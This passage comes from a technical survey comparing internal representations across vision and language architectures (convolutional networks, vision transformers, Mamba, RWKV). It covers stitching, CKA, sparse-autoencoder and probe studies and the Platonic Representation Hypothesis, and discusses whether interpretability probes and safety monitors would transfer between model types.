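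In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes and to different architectures. Their results with small ResNets cast doubt on treating successful stitching as evidence of similarity. They could feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. The receiving layers were trained on early features, which the stitch was probably not reproducing. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it found some other representation that gave similar outputs, which fits the later experiments by Smith and colleagues with colours and noise.

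*Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) joined convolutional networks to vision transformers in one experiment, but it aimed to produce networks with a range of computing requirements and accuracies. It trained its main stitched networks for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and accuracy after that much training is weak evidence about how well the original representations matched.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that two common ways of training the map, matching features at the join and optimising only the final task, fail on large pretrained vision models. The paper also trains the map so that the stitched network reproduces the receiving network's final features, and its stitched models beat controls in which a network was stitched to itself. Most large pretrained vision models are transformers, so this result is again mainly about differences in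 training, and there is still little stitching evidence comparing convolution with attention.

### Units and features in common

Whole-layer scores also don't show which features two networks share. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for individual units that respond to the same thing in different networks. It covered three ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and three image generators, and their training objectives varied. This makes it one of the few fine-grained studies that actually compare convolution with attention.

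The researchers started with 1,600 pictures from a generator. Each unit produces a map of where in the picture it is active. They resized these maps to a common resolution and correlated every unit in the generator with every unit in the other network, at any layer. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. Units counted as common to several networks only if they matched the same unit in the generator.

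After merging duplicates, the researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts for a given set of networks and images. Some were parts of objects, such as a person's hand or head, and others were contours, shading or the colour red. In the generators, they could remove the beer from a picture of a glass by lowering the activation of a matched unit and searching for an input that produced the lowered value.

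Fifty concepts is few for networks with tens of thousands of units, and some of the matches may be partly spurious. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a generator and a ResNet both had a "tongue" unit active where the tongue would normally be.

Some of the same researchers have since measured how the number of shared units changes with size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched vision models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters with image generators of similar size. The count R of shared neurons followed a power law in the total number of neurons x:

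R = c·x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. Nearest-neighbour matching always yields some pairs, because the most correlated pair of neurons in any two networks counts as a match. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend with size.

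All the networks in this study were transformers, so the power law may not hold between architectures. The shrinking fraction also doesn't mean that large models have less in common. Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinkage by supposing that a network represents each of its most useful features with a single neuron and the rest with mixtures of neurons peculiar to that network. Two networks could then share a feature that no single neuron in either represents. Finding such features requires a dictionary like that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

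Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on three vision models at once. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all shared one code of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, they encoded a batch of images with one randomly chosen model's encoder and used the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of all three:

loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Encodeᵢ(Aᵢ)·Dⱼ‖

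Here Aⱼ holds model j's activations and Dⱼ is that model's part of the dictionary. A concept lowers the loss most when it helps with every model.

The three models were DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. They differ in training objective and data, but all are vision transformers, so the study can't show how much a convolutional network would share with them.

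To see which concepts the models shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each concept was active in each model and computed the entropy of those counts, scaled from 0 to 1. A concept equally active in all three models scores 1, and one equally active in two models but never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The scores clustered near 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 concepts were at the top of the scale, and few scored below 0.2, which indicates a concept active almost only in one model.

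The models matched much less closely on the stricter test of whether a concept is active on the same patches of the same images, which equal counts don't guarantee.

| Model | Activations of a concept that coincide in all three models | Shared concepts also found by an SAE trained on this model alone |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 26.6% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 34.4% | 23% |
| ImageNet classifier | 32.6% | 38% |

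Agreement was far better for the most important concepts. Between 50% and 80% of activations coincided for roughly the hundred concepts that contribute most to reconstructing the activations.

The last column suggests caution about the word "universal". Most of the joint dictionary had no close counterpart in the separate ones, counting any pair with a cosine above 0.5 as a match. Joint training may be finding real features that separate training misses, as Thasarathan and colleagues argue. But it also favors features that the models share, which training an SAE on one model does not, so it probably finds more shared concepts than an unselected sample of features would contain.

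The concepts found in only one model fit the way that model was trained. DINOv2 had features for converging lines, sloping surfaces and the corners of boxes, and its training rewards consistency between different views of the same image. SigLIP had features that responded both to a thing and to its written name, such as the shape of a star and the word "star". A monitor built on DINOv2's geometric features would not carry over to the other two models, which lack those features, even though all three have the same basic architecture.

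### Architecture or training?

The largest comparison that includes both architectures suggests that training is the main influence on the final representation. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 24 convolutional networks and 40 transformers on 23 image datasets. Arranged by similarity, most models with the same kind of training objective grouped together, but models did not obviously group by architecture or size. Models trained on images and captions were the most alike, whatever their architecture.

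The study's main question was whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. The correlation between the pairs' similarities on two datasets averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets. It was highest for models trained without labels or captions and lowest between caption-trained and label-trained models. It was about the same among convolutional networks as among transformers, and slightly lower between the two types.

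Part of the apparent effect of the training objective could come from the training data. Only the caption-trained models had learned from the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier trained on labels.

Ciernik and colleagues also compared only one representation per network, taken at or near the end. This was the class token for most transformers and typically the layer before the classifier for convolutional networks, so the comparison was unlikely to detect differences in layout or in how features develop across layers. Raghu and colleagues compared all the layers and found large differences. The two results are compatible if architecture mostly determines where and how a network builds up its features, while training mostly determines how it summarises an image at the end.

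The stitching results of Bansal and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the CKA clusters, because networks trained with and without labels were nearly interchangeable. Part of the conflict comes from what the two methods measure. Between two small ResNets, one trained with labels and one without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while stitching never raised error by more than 3%. CKA is sensitive to stretched directions and to directions the task doesn't need, which a stitch or a refitted probe can largely ignore. The training objective may therefore matter less for refitting a tool than the CKA clusters suggest. It could matter more for carrying a tool over without refitting, particularly when the tool depends on something that one objective encourages and another doesn't.

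High accuracy doesn't show that a new network's representations resemble those of existing networks, either. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate models whose representations had low similarity. They found no such pairs on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers. This may be because models can classify a broad dataset well in several ways, some of which rely on the background, but have fewer ways to tell one flower from another.

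### Where a tool would have to go

Suppose a researcher has a probe that works halfway up a ResNet-50 and wants one for a vision transformer. On the CKA maps, the closest match is only about a quarter of the way up the transformer. For a probe near the top of the ResNet, the best place would be a little past the middle of the transformer, and the last layers would be a poor choice. The maps average over everything in a layer, so they can suggest where to look but don't show where a particular concept is easiest to read.

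The researcher also has to choose which tokens to probe. Raghu and colleagues trained probes to classify images from single positions. These probes worked well in the higher layers of a ResNet. In a standard vision transformer, probes on patch tokens did poorly, probably because each patch token still mainly represents its own part of the image, while the class token holds information about the whole image. When they trained a transformer to classify from the average of its patch tokens, a probe on a single patch token in the top layers did about as well as one on all of them pooled. So the right place for a probe depends on how the network produces its output as well as on whether it uses convolution or attention.

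Features can even move between layers of a single network as it trains. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained SAEs on each layer of a vision transformer at many points in training and tracked the features from one to the next. They looked for each feature by applying the old SAE to the new activations, which is roughly like copying a tool, and by checking whether a newly trained SAE found it again, which is roughly like refitting the tool. They used both methods because an old SAE can miss a feature that is still there but has rotated, while a new one may fail to learn it.

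The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed, mostly early in training, and it moved towards the input more often than away from it. The deeper layers settled sooner. Since a feature's layer isn't fixed even within one architecture, anyone who moves a fitted tool to a new model should also search that model's layers for the feature.

Both architectures learn edges, colours and parts of objects, which is some reason to expect that probes for these visual concepts would work on either once refitted. None of these studies tested a concept like harmful intent or deception. Comparing the two architectures also can't show whether a safety tool would miss information held in a recurrent state, because neither has one.

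## How alike are recurrent and attention language models?

In small language models trained on the same text, most of the features researchers find in a transformer have a close counterpart in a recurrent model such as Mamba or RWKV, even though the recurrent model has a fixed-size memory. Whole layers match less well than individual features, partly because the two kinds of model seem to scale the directions in their activation spaces differently. The clearest difference is in how much information the activations at the current token contain about where something appeared earlier in the text.

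### Matching features one at a time

Wang and colleagues made the first feature-by-feature comparison, between Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and use the same tokenizer. Any passage therefore becomes the same list of tokens in both, so researchers can compare their features token by token.

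The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each Pythia feature i, they looked for the Mamba feature, at any layer, whose activity correlated with it most:

match(i) = max over j of corr(vᵢ, uⱼ)

Here vᵢ contains the activations of Pythia feature i over the million tokens, and uⱼ contains those of Mamba feature j. The average match was 0.74.

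That number means little by itself, because SAE training and language model training both involve chance. Two SAEs trained on the same activations learn slightly different features, and so do two language models that differ only in their random starting weights. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search in two cases where the architecture stayed the same.

| Where the researchers looked for matches to Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
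|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| SAEs on another Pythia, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The practical ceiling for this method is thus about 0.81, not 1. The score falls by 0.05 with another Pythia and by only 0.02 more with Mamba. The two reference values therefore suggest that architecture accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.74 and 1.

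Changing architecture could lower the average correlation by slightly more than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers, so its SAEs had about 590,000 candidate features against 295,000 in the second Pythia, and extra candidates can only raise the best correlation. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia, but some matched clearly worse in Mamba.

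The same search on raw neurons found almost no similarity between the two models, as expected when their axes don't correspond. The researchers also repeated the SAE comparison with RWKV-169M and got slightly weaker matches, but they couldn't tell whether the architecture or the quality of the SAEs was responsible.

The best matches were mostly simple features. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity based on the ten passages that activated it most. The simplest features respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket. Both models receive that token as input, so a feature for it requires hardly any computation and is active in the same places in both. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A matched pair of these could share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. Most features with correlations below about 0.2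 had no recognisable meaning.

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, so simple features contribute a lot to the average of 0.74. A feature for deception or harmful intent would be complex, and complex features had weaker matches. They also matched less well between the two Pythias, so the architecture is not the main cause. Whatever the cause, a ​weaker match would make such a feature just as hard to reuse in another model. SAEs also capture only some of a model's features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare features SAEs miss may differ more.

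### Why 99.98% can mean very little

A later study reported a much more striking result. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a transformer feature. They compared one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one middle layer of Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active on a token, not how strongly, and scored every pair of features by their overlap:

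J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

The researchers kept the highest score for each of the 12,288 Mamba features and counted a feature as aligned if that score was above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the scores. The highest scores ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means that both are active on about 520 of the same tokens. Even the best pair, at 0.41, would share only about 580.

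Whether 0.35 is better than chance depends on how often the features are active. For two unrelated features that are each active on a fraction p of tokens, the expected score is about

p / (2 − p)

Chance would give a score of only 0.005 if both features were active on 1% of tokens, which would make 0.35 impressive, but it would give 0.35 if they were active on 52%. Choosing the best of 32,768 Pythia features for each Mamba feature raises the chance level further. The narrow range of scores is also odd, because Wang and colleagues found many single-token features that matched almost perfectly, and one would expect some of those to score far above 0.41 here.

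Nagaraj and colleagues call their categories descriptive and recommend that future work establish a baseline from random pairs. Until someone does, the 99.98% figure adds almost nothing to the evidence from Wang and colleagues. It doesn't support the paper's suggestion that interpretability methods probably transfer to Mamba with high fidelity.

The study's main example of a difference is just as uncertain. One Mamba feature was active on slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest Pythia feature was active only on line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated things. But Mamba's SAE dictionary was less than half the size of Pythia's, which could also cause this mixing.

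### The same algorithm, one token later

Similar features could still come from different computations. Wang and colleagues checked this for *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the model should predict "Potter". (Assume that each name is one token.)

A transformer does this with two attention heads in different layers. One head records at the position of "Potter" that "Harry" came just before it. When "Harry" appears again, the other head uses that information to find the position and copies "Potter" from it.

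To find out how Mamba does it, the researchers used *path patching*. They ran the model on a sequence with a repeated pattern and on a copy with a different token in place of "Potter". They then copied one piece of the activations from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the model's score for the right answer fell. Replacing the recurrent state at layer 17, just before the second "Harry", lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. Replacing any other layer's state lowered it by no more than about 2.

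Mamba uses much the same algorithm. It stores the pair in its state and retrieves "Potter" when "Harry" returns. Mamba's short convolution combines "Harry" and "Potter", but the combination enters the state one token later than "Potter". Altering what entered the state at "Potter" had almost no effect, while altering what entered at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. The same delay appeared in a task where the model must identify which of two people received an object. The researchers don't know why Mamba does this.

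A delay of one token could matter for a tool that works on the recurrent state, because a tool that read this layer's state at "Potter" would be too early to find the pair. This evidence comes from one small model, though, and Wang and colleagues compared the two algorithms by inspection, without measuring how similar they are.

### Whole layers differ in shape

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-1.4B and four transformers with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo). The models came from different developers, so most pairs did not share training data. Because different tokenizers split a text differently, the researchers averaged each model's activations over all the tokens of an input.

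They wrote two sets of 200 short inputs, including facts, questions, nonsense and code. For their main comparison, they left out the code and the non-English text, which every model placed far from everything else. They then compared models in pairs, measuring how often an input had the same nearest neighbour in both models' final layers (mutual kNN with k = 1).

| Pairs of models | First set of inputs | Second set of inputs |
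|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Mamba and a transformer | 0.230 | 0.306 |
| Chance | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Every pair of models agreed far more than chance would predict, but the four pairs that included Mamba agreed least in both sets. One of those pairs was Mamba and Pythia, which share their training text and tokenizer, so differences in data don't fully explain the gap. Summarising each input by an average may explain part of it, since Mamba's last token separated the categories better than its average did.

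Linear maps gave a different ranking. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map from each model's final layer to every other's, then tested whether a new input's mapped activations were closest to the other model's activations for the same input, out of 32 candidates. Accuracy averaged 82% on the first set and 85% on the second, compared with 3% by chance. The most accurate map, at 97%, was between Mamba and SmolLM2. Mamba's activations therefore contain much of the same information in a different arrangement. A rotation wouldn't lower the neighbour scores, so Mamba's space is probably stretched or centred differently.

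This small study was run entirely on one laptop. It fitted maps with up to four million weights on only 128 inputs, and its test, picking one input out of 32, is fairly easy.

A larger experiment also found low raw similarity but useful linear maps. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared a recurrent RWKV-4 model with a Pythia transformer, both with about 7 billion parameters. Linear CKA between layers with the same number averaged 0.05. But on text not used for fitting, a linear map plus a constant predicted 49% of the variance in Pythia's activations from RWKV's, and 54% in the other direction.

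The two results are compatible because the researchers prepared the activations differently for each. They computed CKA on raw activations, where a few dominant directions can push the score towards zero, but rescaled every dimension to equal variance before fitting the maps.

Dominant directions may also explain why two studies disagree about the middle layers. Gabriel and colleagues measured the distances between inputs in each model and correlated them across models. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.65 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle. Wang and colleagues found that features matched at similar relative depths, so a feature at layer 6 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 12 of Mamba. In the middle layers of Gabriel and colleagues' transformers, two directions held at least 98% of the variance, compared with 10 to 20% in Mamba, so distances between whole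 activations in the transformers depend mostly on those two directions. An SAE can still pick out the smaller features that the models share.

The gap between Mamba and the transformers also varied by layer. Three quarters of the way through the layers, pairs with Mamba shared nearest neighbours almost as often as pairs of transformers did. The gap was largest at the final layer, where the nearest neighbours changed considerably, and in related ways, in three of the four transformers but changed little in Mamba. The low scores in the table may therefore have more to do with how transformers prepare their output than with how the models represent text in earlier layers.

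### Can one model continue from the other's activations?

Kotama and colleagues also stitched their two models together. They trained a small network to translate between the two residual streams, using activations from about 2,000 short passages of instructions and answers.

| Model | Accuracy on school science questions (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% |
| 5 layers of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2% |
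| 25 layers of Pythia, then 7 of RWKV | 59.6% |
| 5 layers of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6% |
| 25 layers of RWKV, then 7 of Pythia | 47.0% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The early joins are weak evidence of similarity, because after five layers the stream may hold little beyond the words themselves, and the second model can do most of the computation itself. The join after 25 layers of Pythia is more informative. RWKV's last seven layers could use most of what Pythia had computed by then, although Pythia's last seven layers used RWKV's activations much less effectively.

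The translation did not work well on other kinds of text. On Wikipedia articles, the model with five Pythia layers had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone and 16.2 for Pythia alone. A plain linear map fitted on Wikipedia text lowered it to 21.7, so the original translation caused at least part of the increase.

Gabriel and colleagues found a similar limit when they built a single space for all five of their models. They reduced each model's activations to the same number of dimensions, giving a matrix Xₘ for model m, and chose a rotation Rₘ for each so that all the models lay as close as possible to their common average G:

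minimise Σₘ ‖XₘRₘ − G‖²

In this space, the researchers could match an input in one model to the same input in another over 90% of the time at the final layer. On new kinds of input, with ten candidates each and so a 10% chance of guessing correctly, accuracy was still 90% for commands and for lists, and 81% for ordinary prose full of numbers, but only 30% for mathematical expressions. Accuracy on code and non-English text rose from 45% to 84% when the researchers included them in the fitting. Mathematical notation might improve in the same way, but they didn't try it.

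Kotama and colleagues' models were unusually easy to join because they had the same tokenizer, depth and width, and had learned from much of the same text. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the shared variance reflected meaning and how much reflected word identity, position or grammar. They translated only the residual stream, and the receiving layers built their own memory from the translated activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a recurrent state corresponds to anything in a transformer's cache.

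### A visible pattern that a probe can't use

Most of these comparisons use models that someone else trained, which makes it hard to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained four models on the same 10 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. Three were modern designs with about 300 million parameters: a transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The fourth, an LSTM, was an older kind of recurrent network and had no residual stream.

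The researchers studied how the models represent the numbers 0 to 999 in their *embeddings*, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In all four models, the embeddings contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding. The table gives the results for the modern designs with two training algorithms, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

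| Model | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

The transformer did best with Muon, and Mamba-2 did best with AdamW. Changing the training algorithm made about as much difference as changing the architecture.

The probes failed completely on the LSTM, even though its repeating patterns were stronger than the transformer's. To see why, group the numbers by last digit. Let S_B measure how far apart the groups' average embeddings are, and S_W how much the embeddings vary within each group. A linear probe works well when some direction v makes this ratio large:

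(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

A repeating pattern shows only that the group averages differ, which is what the top of the fraction measures. In the LSTM, variation within the groups was much larger than those differences. Fu and colleagues found the same repeating patterns in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text, so a network can learn them without learning anything useful about last digits.

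Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its score from chance to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling odd numbers from even ones. For this concept, a residual stream mattered more than the choice between attention and modern recurrence. But embeddings are a very early stage of processing, and last digits are a much simpler concept than anything a safety monitor would have to detect.

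### What the current token reveals about earlier text

By design, the architectures differ most in their memory, and the largest study in this area found a clear difference there. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 pretrained models, of which six were transformers, nine were recurrent and six were hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. The hybrids included recent models such as Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-H-8B.

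The researchers gave each model a list of 35 keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of 11 possible positions held the requested pair. In a second task, the prompt contained a question and 13 documents, and the probe predicted which of seven possible positions held the document with the answer. The table shows average probe accuracy at each model's best layer.

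| Models | Key and value, all positions | Key and value, middle | Documents, all positions | Documents, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 88.2% | 68.2% | 51.7% |
| Recurrent | 65.0% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 15.2% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 98.2% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

When the answer was in a middle document, the probe did barely better than chance on the recurrent models. They may still have held the answer in their recurrent state, which the probe didn't read.

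These averages mix models with different training data. Comparing Mamba2-2.7B with a hybrid version that has some attention layers is cleaner, because both were trained on the Pile. At the final layer, the probe for the key's position was right 55.1% of the time on the purely recurrent model and 90.8% on the hybrid.

The difference did not show up in the overall geometry of this pair. Hoang and colleagues measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which a model's token vectors spread. On this task, both models' effective rank fell sharply towards the output, to 10.0% of its peak in the recurrent model and 11.7% in the hybrid.

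Effective rank also didn't separate the architectures cleanly. Across seven datasets, transformers kept an average of 87% of their peak effective rank at the output and recurrent models kept 55%, but Gated DeltaNet kept 92%. Hybrids ranged from 15% to 83%. When the researchers replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models had the higher effective rank at the output, so their loss of rank comes from training rather than from recurrence itself.

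Where a model holds earlier information can matter a great deal for a safety monitor. If a monitor has to identify which of 13 documents contains a hidden malicious instruction, the activations at the last token might be enough on a transformer or a hybrid, but on a purely recurrent model it might have to read the activations for each document as the model processes it, or look inside the recurrent state.

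## Are all networks converging on one representation of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the similarities between particular networks are part of a general trend. They hypothesized that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Training data correspond to the shadows, and better networks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

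The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than convergence on one representation. Image models and language models represent broad categories similarly, but fine distinctions much less so, and researchers dispute whether their overall similarity grows as models improve. Representations are far more similar among networks trained on the same kind of data, which is the more relevant comparison for a new architecture.

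### The evidence from vision models and captions

Huh and colleagues' first experiment covered 78 vision models: 61 ResNets and 17 vision transformers. They tested each model on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured how similar the representations were within each group, using mutual kNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. Representations were more similar in the groups that solved more tasks.

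This result pools architectures, so it doesn't show how close the convolutional networks were to the transformers. It also doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of training data. Forty-nine of the ResNets were small models, each trained on a different image collection, some of them synthetic. Weak models may have differed from one another partly because their training images were very different.

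The second experiment compared models that had no input in common. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether items had the same neighbours in both kinds of model. For example, if a vision model placed a photograph of a bridge near one of a canal, they checked whether a language model placed the two captions near each other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

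The agreement was still low. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference.

The score also depended on how the researchers measured it. They chose mutual kNN because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argued that it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how dissimilar very different things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. For the language models, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal. Every model in the caption experiment was a transformer, so it doesn't test convergence between architectures.

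### What the "model of reality" is

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that makes the phrase "model of reality" more precise. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. A network learns by *contrastive* training, which here means learning to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random.

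The ideal solution for such a network is a representation f whose dot products satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here c is a constant and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose forks and knives each appear in 1% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes. If they instead appear together in 0.5%, which is 50 times as often, their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9.

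Because each event has exactly one image and one description, the probabilities are the same for both. An ideal image network and an ideal text network therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, up to the constant. The constant cancels when one computes distances:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b)

So every distance is the same in both networks, and their representations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that this is much stronger than what the caption experiment tested, which was whether some of the nearest neighbours match.

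The shared "reality" in this argument is a table of which things occur together. Such a table can reflect a good deal about the world. Huh and colleagues measured how often colours appear near each other in small photographs and used this to arrange the colours in space. The arrangement roughly matched both human colour perception and language models' representations of colour. But the table leaves out some things one might want from a model of reality, such as what causes what.

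Some philosophers and researchers accept much of the evidence but reject the Platonic interpretation. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between observations, so it doesn't require an ideal object behind them. On this reading, networks converge on the way people currently use words and images, which changes over time. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between networks can't establish what a representation is about. An internal state that responds to dogs might also respond to horses in poor light, and two networks could share that state without either representing dogs as such. They suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state.

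The argument's assumptions also rarely hold exactly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a description can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. They suggest that when inputs such as text and images contain different information, this may limit how far networks can converge. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

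The proof doesn't depend on architecture because it assumes that the network reaches the ideal solution. It therefore gives no reason to think that a particular new architecture would reach that solution.

### Does the trend survive a correction for chance?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the caption experiment and corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the captions among the images. Chance was a serious concern because some models' representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were captioned images. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and took each pair's best score across all combinations of layers. They correlated these scores with the language models' ability.

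| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in mutual kNN survived correction, while trends in measures that depend on all distances became much weaker. Sufficiently large video models gave a similar result. A version of CKA that weights only short distances also showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

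*From Plato to Aristotle* shows that correcting similarity scores for chance can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers whose activations spread over more directions. When researchers shuffle the inputs and take the best score over all layers, the result tends to be close to the highest chance level of any layer. The real match may be at other layers, where chance similarity is much lower.

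For example, suppose that a small language model has a best score of 0.30 and a chance threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are

small model: (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.22

large model: (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14

The larger model scored higher than the smaller one before the correction but lower after it. This reversal is misleading if the larger model's threshold is high only because of a layer unrelated to the match.

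The researchers found this pattern in real models. They correlated CKA with size within four families of language models, averaging over 17 vision transformers.

| Family | Best-layer CKA, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After the correction, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the scores grew faster than the thresholds. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs remains an open question. The correction is still a sound test of whether a best-layer score beats chance, but it seems a poor way to compare models of different sizes.

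This reply doesn't establish convergence either. Two of the four families had only three sizes of model, too few for a statistically convincing trend. Whether larger models appeared to converge or diverge could also depend on how extreme activations were handled. Huh and colleagues had clipped them before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the models' layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN, the measure that had survived every other correction.

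A third group, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), disputes Gröger and colleagues' account of what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that CKA differs from mutual kNN in two ways: it covers the whole set of inputs, and it uses the sizes of distances. To separate the two, they built a *minimum spanning tree* for each model, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. They counted the links that two models shared, ignoring the links' lengths. This overlap generally rose with model size, even after correction for chance. When they also required the lengths to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs across the whole set, not just between close neighbours.

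The tree is less global than it sounds. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so it mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours. In the image and language models that *From Plato to Aristotle* examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, usually matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size was established for them.

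Image and language models differ in which things they place closer together, not only in the scale of their distances. The same paper tested whether the order of distances matched by looking for an increasing function that would turn one model's distances into the other's. After fitting a straight line, allowing any increasing curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis can't be judged true or false until someone specifies which differences to ignore. Ignoring any difference that an invertible linear map could remove makes convergence almost trivial on a small sample, but models with different widths and objectives generally can't meet a standard that requires all distances to match. In practice, the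 choice can depend on the safety tool. A refitted linear probe can largely compensate for stretching, but a probe moved by rotation alone can't.

### Does the agreement survive a larger sample?

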